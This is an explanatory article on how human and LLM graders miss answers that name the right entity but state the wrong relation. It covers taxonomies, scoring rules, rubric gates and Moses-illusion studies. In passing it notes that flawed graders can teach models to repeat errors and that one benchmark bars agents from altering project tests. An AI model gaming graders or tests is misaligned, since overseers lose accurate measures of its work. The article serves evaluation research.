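# Grading answers that name the right entity but give it the wrong relation

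## What counts as a right entity with a wrong relation

A factual answer usually states a relation between two entities, such as people, places, objects, substances, events or concepts. In "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin", the entities are Fleming and penicillin, and the relation is "discovered". Each entity also has a role in the relation, with Fleming as the discoverer and penicillin as the thing discovered. Computer scientists often store facts this way, as triples of subject, predicate and object.

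A near-miss answer names the right entity but gives it the wrong relation or role. For example, a language model asked what Howard Florey did for penicillin might reply that he discovered it. But Fleming discovered penicillin, and Florey led the Oxford team that made it a usable medicine more than a decade later. A grader, the person or program that marks the answer, makes a false pass when it marks a wrong answer correct.

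The history of penicillin makes this false pass easy. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017), Fleming noticed in 1928 that bacteria would not grow around a mould on one of his plates. He named the active agent penicillin and published in 1929, but could not purify it. At Oxford, Ernst Chain came across the article and suggested to his supervisor, Florey, that he try to isolate the compound. Florey assembled a team in 1939. Norman Heatley grew the mould in quantity, Chain purified the drug and Florey oversaw the animal experiments. In one experiment, the team infected eight mice with streptococcus and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive.

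None of that is discovering penicillin, yet Fleming, Chain and Florey shared the 1945 Nobel Prize, and the prize's page *Sir Howard Florey* gives the reason as "the discovery of penicillin and its curative effect in various infectious diseases". A grader who looks for Florey, penicillin and discovery together will find all three in one authoritative sentence. Other records separate the roles. One of the 1945 nominations, in the archive entry *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, credits Fleming with the discovery and Florey with the curative effect. *NOBEL PRIZE AWARDS* (1945), a newspaper report in the Dominion, says the Karolinska Institute recognised Fleming as the real discoverer and praised the other two for exploiting the discovery.

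### Graders and the cost of a false pass

People mark answers, as do simple rules that look for an expected name or number, but other models now do much of the marking. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a language model prompted with criteria to apply to another model's output. Judges are cheaper and faster than people, but they tend to favour their own writing, and a judge that gives an answer the same mark every time may still disagree with human graders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways to use a judge: score a single answer, pick the better of two, or score an answer against a reference answer held to be correct. The guide recommends using a reference for factual tasks, because the judge may not know the facts.

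A reward model gives an answer a number, and it learns to do so from human choices. People see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and developers fit the model so that preferred answers get higher numbers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If "Florey discovered penicillin" and "Florey led the team that made penicillin a drug" get the same reward, the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. If the first answer, which is false, scores one point higher, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer it.

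Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those numbers in training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into fitting the reward model and then adjusting the language model to make preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as the target that training optimises. If the reward model passes a wrong answer, training can therefore teach the language model to repeat the error.

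Missing these errors also weakens oversight. People who supervise AI systems cannot read everything those systems write, so they rely on graders to measure how often the answers are wrong and flag the ones that need a second look. A missed error inflates the accuracy figure and never reaches the person who could have caught it. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test error detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that in systems of several AI agents, one agent's unfaithful output may go into memory or to other agents, and a local mistake can grow into a failure of the whole system. Near misses seem likely to spread this way, since a later check of the names alone would find nothing wrong.

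### Three kinds of near miss

An answer with **reversed roles** has the right entities and the right relation but swaps the entities. Florey supervised Chain, so "Chain supervised Florey" is a reversal. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Lionel Messi acquires the football club Paris Saint-Germain, when the club acquired him. This error is possible only when the relation has a direction, so it can't occur with "Florey was a colleague of Chain", which is also true with the names swapped.

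Word order is an unreliable guide to which entity plays which role in a relation. In Czech and Slovak, for example, a case ending can mark the subject even when it comes after the object. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes*, had language models write sentences from triples in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and had LLM judges check the sentences. They therefore told the judges to work out each entity's role from grammar and meaning, and to call a relation reversed only if the sentence meant the reverse of the triple.

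**A wrong relation between the right entities** may be the opposite of the true relation or merely a different one. "Florey discovered penicillin" states a different relation. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) gives an example of the opposite, in which the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 according to the source article but rejected it according to the summary.

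A relation can be close to the right one but too strong or too weak. "Florey made penicillin a usable drug single-handedly" overstates his role, and "Florey assisted the Oxford team" understates it, because he assembled and led the team. Kochelka and colleagues have a subtler case, in which the triple gave Ľubomír Lisý's field as neurology and the model Gemma 4 31B wrote that he is a neurologist. Many careful readers would accept that sentence, and he may well be one, but a person can work in a field without holding the profession named after it.

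The distinction between a different relation and an overstated one is not always clear. One could defend "discovered" as a mere exaggeration, since the Oxford team did find out what penicillin could do in a living body. "Florey discovered penicillin's curative effect" would be a fair answer by the terms of the 1945 nomination, but only because it changes the thing discovered from penicillin to its curative effect, which the original answer did not do.

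### Wrong entities, incomplete answers and vague ones

Other faulty answers resemble near misses. If the question is who led the Oxford team, "Fleming" is the wrong entity. If the question is what Florey did for penicillin, "he assembled a team at Oxford in 1939" is correct but incomplete because it omits the part that matters, while "he did important work on penicillin" is vague because it would be just as true of Chain, Heatley or Fleming.

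A useful test is whether the answer contains anything false. Near-miss answers and answers with the wrong entity both do. Incomplete and vague answers may deserve no marks, but everything in them can be true. The test needs most care with weak relations, which are wrong only when they rule out the true one. "Florey was involved in developing penicillin" is vague but true. "Florey assisted the team" counts as a near miss because it suggests that somebody else was in charge, which is false.

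### What the question holds fixed

The same answer can have the right entity and the wrong relation for one question, but the wrong entity for another. "Florey discovered penicillin" gives the wrong relation in reply to "What did Florey do for penicillin?", because that question names both entities and asks only how they are related. In reply to "Who discovered penicillin?", which asks for a person, the same sentence gives the wrong entity. Shortening the second answer to "Howard Florey" makes this clearer, since it names the wrong man, even though he was closely connected to the discovery.

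In running text, there is no question to determine whether an error lies in the entity or the relation. Mishra and colleagues, who built the benchmark FAVABench from model responses that people had annotated for errors, define an entity error as one that changing a single entity would fix, and a relation error as one where a verb, preposition or adjective states the wrong relationship. "Florey discovered penicillin" fits both definitions, because changing either "Florey" to "Fleming" or "discovered" to "helped to develop" would make it true. Annotators have to choose one label, and they probably favour "entity" because replacing a name is usually the simpler edit. This would make relation errors look rarer than they are.

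### How published taxonomies code these errors

Researchers sort hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by language models, into types, but they disagree about which type includes role swaps.

| Work | Label for reversed roles | Label for a wrong relation between right entities |
|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | Entity error | Predicate error, also called relation error |
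| Mishra and colleagues (FAVABench) | Relation error | Relation error |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Reversed relation | Incorrect relation |

In FRANK, a benchmark of machine-written news summaries, Pagnoni and colleagues divide an event into a predicate and its participants, and they count a swap as an error in the participants. In FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues use the Messi swap as their example of a relation error. Both choices are defensible, but "relation error" covers such swaps in FAVABench and not in FRANK.

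Error rates in FRANK and FAVABench therefore can't be compared directly. Across all the summarisers in FRANK, 10% of errors were predicate errors and 36% were entity errors. In FAVABench, relation errors made up 4.7% of the errors in responses from ChatGPT (a 2023 version) and 2.8% of those from Llama 2 70B, while entity errors made up 42.7% and 55.7%. The share of relation errors is given as 2% in an appendix to the same paper. The lower figures in FAVABench don't show that models got better at relations between the two studies. Counting FRANK's swaps as relation errors would raise its 10% by an unknown amount and widen the gap. The tasks also differ, since FRANK's systems summarised an article they were given and FAVABench's models answered open questions.

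Annotators often disagree about labels even when they use the same scheme. FAVABench's annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. In FRANK, when the majority chose "predicate error", annotators who disagreed often chose the label for information from outside the article. Both labels can fit, because if the article never mentions a rejection, "rejected" is both the wrong relation and an addition.

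Newer schemes spread these cases across even more categories. *InFi-Check* (2026) keeps FRANK's predicate and entity labels but puts reversed logical relationships in a separate category for links between statements. *HAD* (2025) classifies reversed cause and effect as a "factual inference error", the same class as mixing up two people. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), which covers relation extraction from academic articles, counts direction errors separately from other wrong relations and checks for them in directional relations such as "part of".

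Kochelka and colleagues distinguish reversed relations from incorrect ones most clearly. A reversed relation keeps the entities, and often the general relation, but swaps the entities' roles. An incorrect relation keeps the entities but joins them with a different predicate. Their rubric gives a reversal 2 out of 5 and a single wrong predicate 4. It still has no separate category for overstatement. The neurologist example falls under "incorrect relation", while claims that the judge tagged as over-specific fall under "hallucination".

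The study covers nine open-weight models, with 11,388 outputs from each. It reports rates as percentages of all outputs and does not give raw counts. The ranges below cover inputs that the models themselves had classified as factual, fictional or counterfactual.

| Models and judge | Reversed relation | Incorrect relation |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, judged by Kimi K3 | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–1.3% |
| Small models, judged by Kimi K3 | 2.6–2.9% | 4.1–6.1% |
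| Small models, judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 2.9–4.1% | 2.8–5.0% |

These labels come from an LLM judge. Kochelka and colleagues warn that such labels are less stable than the judges' scores, and they attribute the differences between the two judges to the judges' sensitivity. The figures suggest that both faults still occur and that, when models are given the facts, large ones commit them less often. The figures include no rate for near misses in answers from memory or for near misses that a judge overlooked.

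Belikova and Rykov compare FRANK, FAVABench and many other schemes, and describe the mapping between the schemes' categories as many-to-many. They add that a benchmark with only two labels, hallucinated or not, doesn't distinguish an entity substitution from a contradiction. Anyone who wants a rate for near misses from existing data will usually have to recode the individual answers, with role swaps in a separate column and the question beside each answer.

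## Writing the answer key and the scoring rule

Someone has to write the answer key and choose a rule for comparing answers with it before grading starts. Some rules can't separate a near miss from a correct answer, however carefully the grader applies them. For example, the correct answer to "Which company bought YouTube?" is Google. The answer "YouTube bought Google" names the right company but reverses the buyer and the company bought.

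### Rules that match words

Exact match passes an answer only if it is the same string as the key, usually after capitalization and punctuation are removed. The swap fails, whether the key is "Google" or "Google bought YouTube", but so does the true answer "Google acquired YouTube". Exact match is therefore practical only when the answer is a bare name or number. But a bare "Google" states no relation, so the grader takes the relation from the question and can't see any mistake the writer would have made in stating it.

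A "contains" match passes any answer that includes the key. If the key lists only "Google", the swap passes, and so does "Google sold YouTube". Lengthening the key to "Google bought YouTube" blocks both, but then the rule rejects "Google acquired YouTube" and passes "It is a myth that Google bought YouTube".

Word-overlap F1 gives a score from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them:

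F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Word order doesn't affect the score. "YouTube bought Google" has the same three words as the reference, "Google bought YouTube", so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.0. "Google acquired YouTube" and "Google sold YouTube" each share two of the three words with the reference, so both get 0.67. The rule therefore scores the swapped answer above a correct paraphrase, and gives the paraphrase the same score as a false statement. Comparing pairs of neighbouring words would lower the swapped answer's score to 0, because neither "YouTube bought" nor "bought Google" occurs in the reference, but "Google acquired YouTube" would also get 0.

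Rules like these can still look accurate, because the words in a student's answer predict the mark quite well. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014) describes scoring models trained on answers to ten questions from US state tests. A model that used only words, word stems and character sequences reached an average agreement of .745 with human markers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding all the other features, including grammatical dependencies between words, raised it to .758. Presumably most students who know the right terms also connect them correctly.

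Higgins and colleagues favoured the grammatical features anyway, because they worried that test-takers would study the scoring method and learn to produce relevant vocabulary without the understanding. Language models may already do this. They rarely lack the vocabulary, so the words in their answers are probably weaker evidence of whether the answers are right.

### Yes/no judgements and their instructions

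In yes/no grading, a person or an LLM judge decides whether the answer is correct. Either can notice that an answer has swapped the buyer and the company it bought, and mark it wrong. Whether they do depends partly on their instructions, and two published prompts for LLM judges give opposing guidance on this.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o mark open answers to general-knowledge and medical questions. Their prompt supplies the question, the answer to be marked, one correct reference answer and one incorrect one. GPT-4o must mark an answer correct if any part of it agrees with the correct reference. It may mark an answer incorrect only if that answer explicitly agrees with the incorrect reference or directly contradicts the correct one.

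The prompt was meant for wordy answers, and it makes some sense for them. When asked in which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born, one model replied that he was born in Oran, Algeria, and added, wrongly, that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He grew up in Oran. If the question is only about his birthplace, it is reasonable to mark that reply correct.

"YouTube bought Google" is harder to grade. If the key is "Google", part of the answer matches it, and the answer contradicts it only if the judge reconstructs the full statement from the question. If the key is "Google bought YouTube", the answer contradicts it but still partly matches. The prompt doesn't specify which rule takes priority, so the grade may depend on the judge model.

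The stricter prompt comes from *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether AI assistants can keep similar or conflicting memories apart. Its judge receives accepted answers, known wrong answers and the supporting facts. It must fail an answer that agrees with a known wrong one, contradicts the accepted ones or misses the key point. When the memories conflict or differ in a detail that matters, it must also give no credit to an answer that removes the distinction without evidence. This rule was written for distinctions between memories, but it can easily be applied to the distinction between a buyer and the thing bought. A judge following it would fail "Google and YouTube joined forces in a 2006 deal" because the sentence does not say who bought whom.

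Both prompts supply at least one wrong answer, so they differ mainly in how much agreement they require for a pass. The choice of wrong answers also matters. If the list for the YouTube question has only "Microsoft" and "Yahoo", it covers wrong entities but not wrong relations, so whoever writes the key should add "YouTube bought Google".

Both teams checked their judges against people. The judge used by Ibrahim and colleagues agreed with two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of 235 answers. The one used by Wang and colleagues had a chance-corrected agreement of .963 with human labels on 225 answers. But Ibrahim's raters followed the same criteria as the judge, and Wang's annotators worked from the same information as the judge. High agreement therefore shows that a judge applies its rule much as people would, but it could be just as high for a rule that passes swaps. Neither team reports results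 for near misses, and the tasks and judge models differ, so we can't tell from these figures which prompt passes fewer near misses.

### Rubrics that add up points

A rubric divides the mark among criteria. Suppose the reference answer is "Google bought YouTube in 2006 for $1.65 billion", and the rubric gives 20% each for naming Google, naming YouTube, giving the year, giving the price and identifying Google as the buyer. "YouTube bought Google in 2006 for $1.65 billion" then scores 80%. "Google bought YouTube" scores 60%, although it is true and answers the question.

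An answer that gets everything right except the relation loses only the weight of the relation criterion. It fails only if that weight is greater than the gap between the pass mark and full marks. With a pass mark of 75%, the relation would need more than 25% of the weight for the answer to fail.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure this weakness with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. For five equally weighted core criteria, it is 80%. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing a panel of personas decided which criteria were essential, so the finding is a disagreement between that model and the experts who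 wrote the rubrics.

An additive rubric can give credit for a name with nothing said about it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a language model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the additive score by 7.3 points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, so the gain was more than noise. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, word for word, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Under this rule, naming an item changed the score by −0.3. These edits weren't near misses, since an answer can name an item without saying anything false about it, but they show how easily an additive rubric gives credit for the entity alone.

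Better wording partly solves this problem. In *KWBench*, a benchmark of 223 workplace tasks, Maloo (2026) tells rubric writers to ask for the mechanism behind an observation. In one example, the response must explain why survivors are the main audience, not just identify them as the audience. In the YouTube rubric, "mentions Google" would become "states that Google was the buyer". Once the criteria for naming the two companies are merged into that one, an answer that swaps the companies' roles no longer earns marks for naming them.

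### A test on 996 science answers

The most direct evidence on scoring relations separately comes from *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, September 2026). The study used 996 student answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of science questions with reference answers. Each answer has an official label of correct or incorrect and a second label that puts it in one of five categories.

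GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen scored every answer in three separate runs, which gave 8,964 sets of scores. Each set had five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 4:

- Concept coverage is whether the answer includes the required concepts.
- Relation accuracy is whether it connects them correctly.
- Reasoning completeness is whether it explains enough.
- Contradiction control is whether it avoids conflict with the reference answer.
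- Domain relevance is whether it stays within the science of the question.

The overall score was the plain average of the five dimension scores. Zhao and Li averaged it over a model's three runs, and an answer passed at 3.0 or more. They also calculated the Pearson correlation between each dimension's score and the official label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Score | GPT | DeepSeek | Qianwen |
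|---|---|---|---|
| Relation accuracy | .651 | .605 | .590 |
| Concept coverage | .606 | .587 | .493 |
| Reasoning completeness | .571 | .598 | .495 |
| Contradiction control | .430 | .285 | .340 |
| Domain relevance | .389 | .476 | .443 |
| Average of all five | .626 | .596 | .556 |

Relation accuracy had the strongest correlation for all three models, though for DeepSeek its lead over reasoning completeness was tiny, and Zhao and Li give no margins of error for these figures. For every model, relation accuracy alone also correlated more strongly with the official label than the average of all five dimensions did (bottom row), because averaging combined the most informative score with weaker ones. The study didn't test a pass mark based on relation accuracy, so these results don't prove that one would have made fewer mistakes.

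A fair number of wrong answers met the pass mark of 3.0. The published figures imply that 250 of the 996 answers were correct and 746 were wrong, and the percentages below are based on those counts.

| Scorer | False passes (share of wrong answers) | False rejections (share of correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 (10%) | 77 (31%) |
| DeepSeek | 86 (12%) | 73 (29%) |
| Qianwen | 44 (6%) | 125 (50%) |
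| All three averaged | 53 (7%) | 103 (41%) |

GPT's false-pass rate was only 10%, but three quarters of the answers were wrong, so wrong answers made up 77 of the 250 it passed (31%). All three models made the same mistake on 89 answers, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected those.

The study doesn't break down the false passes by type of error, so we can't tell how many were near misses, but the scoring rule does allow near misses to pass. A pass needs 15 points out of 20, an average of 3 across the five dimensions. An answer that scores 0 for relation accuracy and 4 on each of the other dimensions averages 16/5 = 3.2, so it passes. If its score for contradiction control also falls to 2, the average is 14/5 = 2.8, and it fails. An answer that scores 0 for relation accuracy can therefore lose only one more point and still pass.

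Reversing a relation usually contradicts the reference answer, so a careful judge should deduct marks for both relation accuracy and contradiction control. This overlap gives the averaging rule some protection against reversed relations, but less against milder errors. For example, an answer that overstates someone's role might get 2 on both dimensions and still average 3.2.

Answers with the official label "contradictory" averaged between 1.1 and 1.5, depending on the model, far below the pass mark. Those labelled partly correct but incomplete averaged between 2.4 and 2.5. The false passes therefore probably included more incomplete answers than reversed ones, though some contradictory answers may have scored well above their average, and a mild near miss might have received either label.

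The study has other limits, most of which Zhao and Li list. They used one collection of science answers, relied on its official labels and had no teachers mark the answers again. They compared the models only with simple text measures, such as Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two. It would give the YouTube swap a perfect score. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, Jaccard overlap scores the correct one higher about 74% of the time, against 87% to 91% for the three models.

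The five-dimension study didn't include a plain holistic judge, meaning the same model asked for a single overall verdict, so nobody can tell whether the five dimensions helped or whether any competent LLM judge would have done as well. The closest comparison is a separate study, *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), which gave Qwen 2.5 72B the question, the reference answer and the label guidelines, and asked for a label directly. Qwen's verdicts on correct versus incorrect were right 76% of the time, compared with 83% to 85% for the models in the five-dimension study. Its chance-corrected agreement was .51, slightly above Qianwen's .494 and below GPT's .589. The two studies used different models and samples, so this comparison is weak evidence.

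### Making the relation a condition of passing

The obvious fix is to keep the average but require a minimum score for the relation. If an answer must average at least 3.0 and score at least 3 for relation accuracy, the answer that averaged 3.2 with no marks for its relation fails, and so does the one that overstated a role.

Several recent benchmarks have rules of this kind, with different penalties. In KWBench, each task has five mandatory criteria, and failing any of them makes the score zero. An answer that meets all five gets

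score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares it meets of two further sets of criteria, one for depth and one for excellence. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a similar rule that it calls "gate-and-score". In one task, an AI agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, and a check for collisions must pass before the shape of the finished part earns anything.

A gentler rule caps the score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 software tasks, lets each task's author mark some criteria as "blockers". If a blocker fails, the score can't rise above a limit such as 60%. The benchmark gives zero only for failing a "gate", such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched.

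Applied to the YouTube rubric, with the buyer as the essential criterion, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | "YouTube bought Google in 2006 for $1.65 billion" | "Google bought YouTube" |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 80% | 60% |
| Cap at 60% if the buyer is wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Zero if the buyer is wrong | 0% | 60% |

The cap lowers the false answer's score only to that of the short true one. It prevents a false pass only if the pass mark is above the cap.

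A scoring rule can give partial credit for a relation that is partly right. The formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The total drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. An answer can therefore partly miss one essential criterion and keep its other marks. For example, "Florey assisted the Oxford team" might get 0.5 for the relation and keep the rest, while "Florey discovered penicillin" would get 0 for the relation and so 0 in total.

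When an answer must meet every condition, a single misjudgement can fail a good answer. Suppose a judge recognises a correctly met condition 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. With one condition, 95% of fully correct answers pass. With five, about 77% do (0.95⁵). So it makes sense to use few conditions and to attach them to the relation that the question asks about. A mistake about Yves Saint Laurent's childhood shouldn't fail a correct answer about his birthplace.

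### When to give partial credit

One argument for partial credit is that people and models can know part of an answer. Someone who writes "YouTube bought Google" knows that there was a takeover and which two companies were involved, while someone who writes "Microsoft" may not. Giving both answers zero hides that difference, which a teacher could use to decide what to explain next.

Partial credit also separates weak performers. Under pass/fail marking, four of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE would have scored between 1.0% and 3.8%, the share of their runs that earned full credit. With partial credit they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. But Vrdoljak and colleagues added the caps and gates because a software change could otherwise lack an essential property and still score well.

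The main objection is that the mark no longer shows whether the statement is true. Suppose one system answers ten questions, gets eight completely right and scores zero on the other two. A second system reverses the relation in all ten and gets 80% for each. Both average 80%, although eight of the first system's answers are true and none of the second's are. Anyone who reads the average as an accuracy rate will think the second system is right 80% of the time.

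Maloo makes a related argument about professional work, where one mistake can spoil the whole. A well-written contract review still leaves the client exposed if it misses the liability clause. In KWBench, models that scored zero on a task still met roughly half of its non-mandatory criteria. Partial credit would have made those answers look half-decent, although they had misread the problem. However, a zero in KWBench doesn't show whether an answer failed one mandatory criterion or all five.

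Each side is right for some uses of a mark. If the mark is used to estimate how often a system's statements are true, or to decide which answers can go out without a second look, grading should be pass or fail, and only answers with the right relation should pass. An exam meant to show how much a student knows can reasonably give some marks for a near miss. A capped score works well for comparing systems that rarely get anything completely right, as long as the share of fully correct answers is reported beside it. In training, a model rewarded with partial credit may learn to give answers that earn only partial credit.

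Whatever the purpose, graders should record the verdict on the relation separately from the total. Zhao and Li kept their five scores separate, and without that they could not have reported that relation accuracy tracked the official labels best. Someone could also use the individual scores, but not the averages alone, to count how many of the 996 answers passed despite a low mark for the relation.

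## How human graders treat partly right answers

A scoring rule can require the right relation, but the grader still has to notice when an answer gives the wrong one. Since 1981, psychologists have studied a similar lapse called the Moses illusion, in which people read a sentence that contradicts something they know and don't notice. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, most people say "two", although they know that Noah took them.

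### What readers miss

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, summarise the first experiments, by Erickson and Mattson. Participants knew the facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable, but 52.3% of their answers to four questions like the one about Moses ignored the false detail. In a second study, people judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and they missed the false detail 26.5% of the time. That version is the closest to grading, because participants judged a claim instead of answering a question.

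People miss a wrong name only if it resembles the right one. When Erickson and Mattson tried several names, people most often missed those closest in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with "Nixon". A shared surname can also be enough. The experiments in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* included questions about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted these questions, even though they knew Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. They hadn't misread the name, and they made this mistake as often as the Moses one when the rest of the sentence was the same.

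*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews four explanations of the illusion that Reder and Kusbit tested in 1991. One was that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer the gist of each question and others to take it literally and say "can't say" if it contained an error. If people noticed the errors, the literal task should have been easier, since the gist task also required ignoring them. But participants were slower and made more mistakes on the literal task.

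Speckmann and Unkelbach weren't fully convinced by this, because people may find the gist task closer to how they normally read. They therefore gave 98 students multiple-choice questions that always showed "can't say" as an option. The students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the questions with a false detail, so politeness is a poor explanation.

Reder and Kusbit measured reading times word by word and found that, if anything, people spent longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it. This is evidence against the idea that people miss the error because they skip over the name, since skipping would shorten the reading time.

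Poor recall does not seem to explain why people miss these errors. When Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts before answering, they knew more of the answers and gave them faster, but caught no more of the errors. The remaining explanation was that people have the fact and the question in mind but compare them only roughly.

### Partial matching

This rough comparison is called partial matching. *The Moses illusion* describes it as two passes, of which many sentences only get the first. For the question about the Ark, it would work like this:

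1. The words "animals", "two of each kind" and "Ark" bring the stored story to mind.
2. A quick check compares the name in the question with that story. Moses fits quite well, because he is also an Old Testament figure who received commands from God and whose story involves water.
3. If the fit is good enough, the reader takes the answer from the story and says "two".
4. If the fit is poor, as with Nixon, the reader looks more closely and finds the error.

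Studying the facts makes the first step easier, but it doesn't make the check in the second step stricter. A reader who has just memorised "Noah took two animals of each kind" has a clearer story in mind, and Moses still fits it. This explains why better access to the facts didn't help in Reder and Kusbit's experiments. Deeper knowledge may help, since Speckmann and Unkelbach mention a later finding that expertise reduces the illusion.

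A near-miss answer should be hard to catch if graders match in this way. "YouTube bought Google" has the same companies and verb as the reference answer, "Google bought YouTube", so a quick check for overlap would find nothing missing. That is a closer match than Moses and Noah, who only resemble each other. Anyone who knows the two companies may still find the idea of YouTube buying Google absurd and look again, but most readers would see nothing odd in "Chain supervised Florey".

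### Better at noticing errors, or just more suspicious?

Someone who starts rejecting more answers will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Kamas and colleagues used signal-detection analysis to separate sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell questions that contain an error from sound ones. Response bias is how ready the person is to call any question faulty. To measure both, they compared how often people said "can't say" to faulty questions (detections) and to sound ones (false alarms).

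They tried four ways to help people notice the errors, with 27 to 52 participants in each experiment, mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University. The table gives each measure without the help and then with it. The sensitivity score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Help given | Errors detected | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalising the correct name in facts studied beforehand | 70% → 75% | 3% → 4% | .888 → .896 |
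| Asking people only to look for errors, not to answer | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | .792 → .827 |
| Capitalising the name in the question | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | .791 → .831 |
| The same, counting only facts that people knew | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | .831 → .864 |
| First asking a question about what sets the wrong name apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | .792 → .836 |

The second row matters most for grading, because much of a grader's job is looking for errors. Detection rose by 22 percentage points, but false alarms roughly doubled and the change in sensitivity wasn't statistically significant. This group had mostly become more suspicious. They were also slower and still missed 38% of the errors.

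Capital letters in the question raised sensitivity, but they also made people more suspicious of sound questions. The only help that raised sensitivity without significantly changing bias was having participants answer another question before the one about the Ark. That earlier question, such as "What sea did Moses part?", brought to mind something true of Moses but not of Noah. Capital letters may have helped less because they draw attention to everything about Moses, including what he shares with Noah.

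Making a question harder to read has a similar drawback. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people who read the questions in a difficult font caught more errors but gave fewer correct answers to sound questions.

### A first answer and a second look

In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested whether time to think helps people notice false details in questions. In the first experiment, 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false detail. They had five seconds for each question while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, which kept them from thinking hard. They then saw the question again with no time limit. The second experiment, with another 100 people, cut the limit to four seconds and used a harder pattern.

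The third experiment had 200 participants, who answered some questions quickly and others slowly. One group saw wrong names that were close to the right one, such as Moses, and the other saw less close names, such as Goliath.

| Experiment | Errors caught when rushed | Errors caught with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| 3, close names | 13.5% | 30.1% |
| 3, less close names | 28.9% | 47.2% |

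More time helped in every case, but people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the errors. Most of these people probably knew the facts, since they answered about nine in ten of the sound questions correctly.

The results also complicate the two-pass account. When people gave the correct answer after thinking, they had already given it under pressure 46% of the time in the first experiment and 28% of the time in the second, harder one. Some readers therefore catch the error on the first pass.

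People who missed an error were also less sure of their answers. In the first experiment, their confidence in rushed answers averaged 72 out of 100 when they missed an error and 90 when they correctly answered a sound question. Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly register the problem even when they answer "two", but don't claim that people consciously notice it.

### How far this applies to grading

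The people in these experiments answered or judged questions from memory, without an answer key. A grader with the key "Google bought YouTube" can compare it with the answer word by word, which should make a swap easier to see. The errors in the experiments were also in the wording of questions that asked about something else, whereas a grader is supposed to examine the claim itself. These differences suggest that graders miss fewer errors than readers do, though tiredness and hundreds of similar answers could make them miss more.

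"Moses took the animals" also contains a different type of error, a wrong entity in an otherwise true statement, while a near-miss answer has the right entity and the wrong relation. Beucler and colleagues included a few questions that come closer. For example, they asked in what year Germany won the Second World War and which country Margaret Thatcher was president of, although she was prime minister. But their accuracy figures pool all 20 questions, so the figures don't show whether people miss a wrong relation more or less often than a wrong name.

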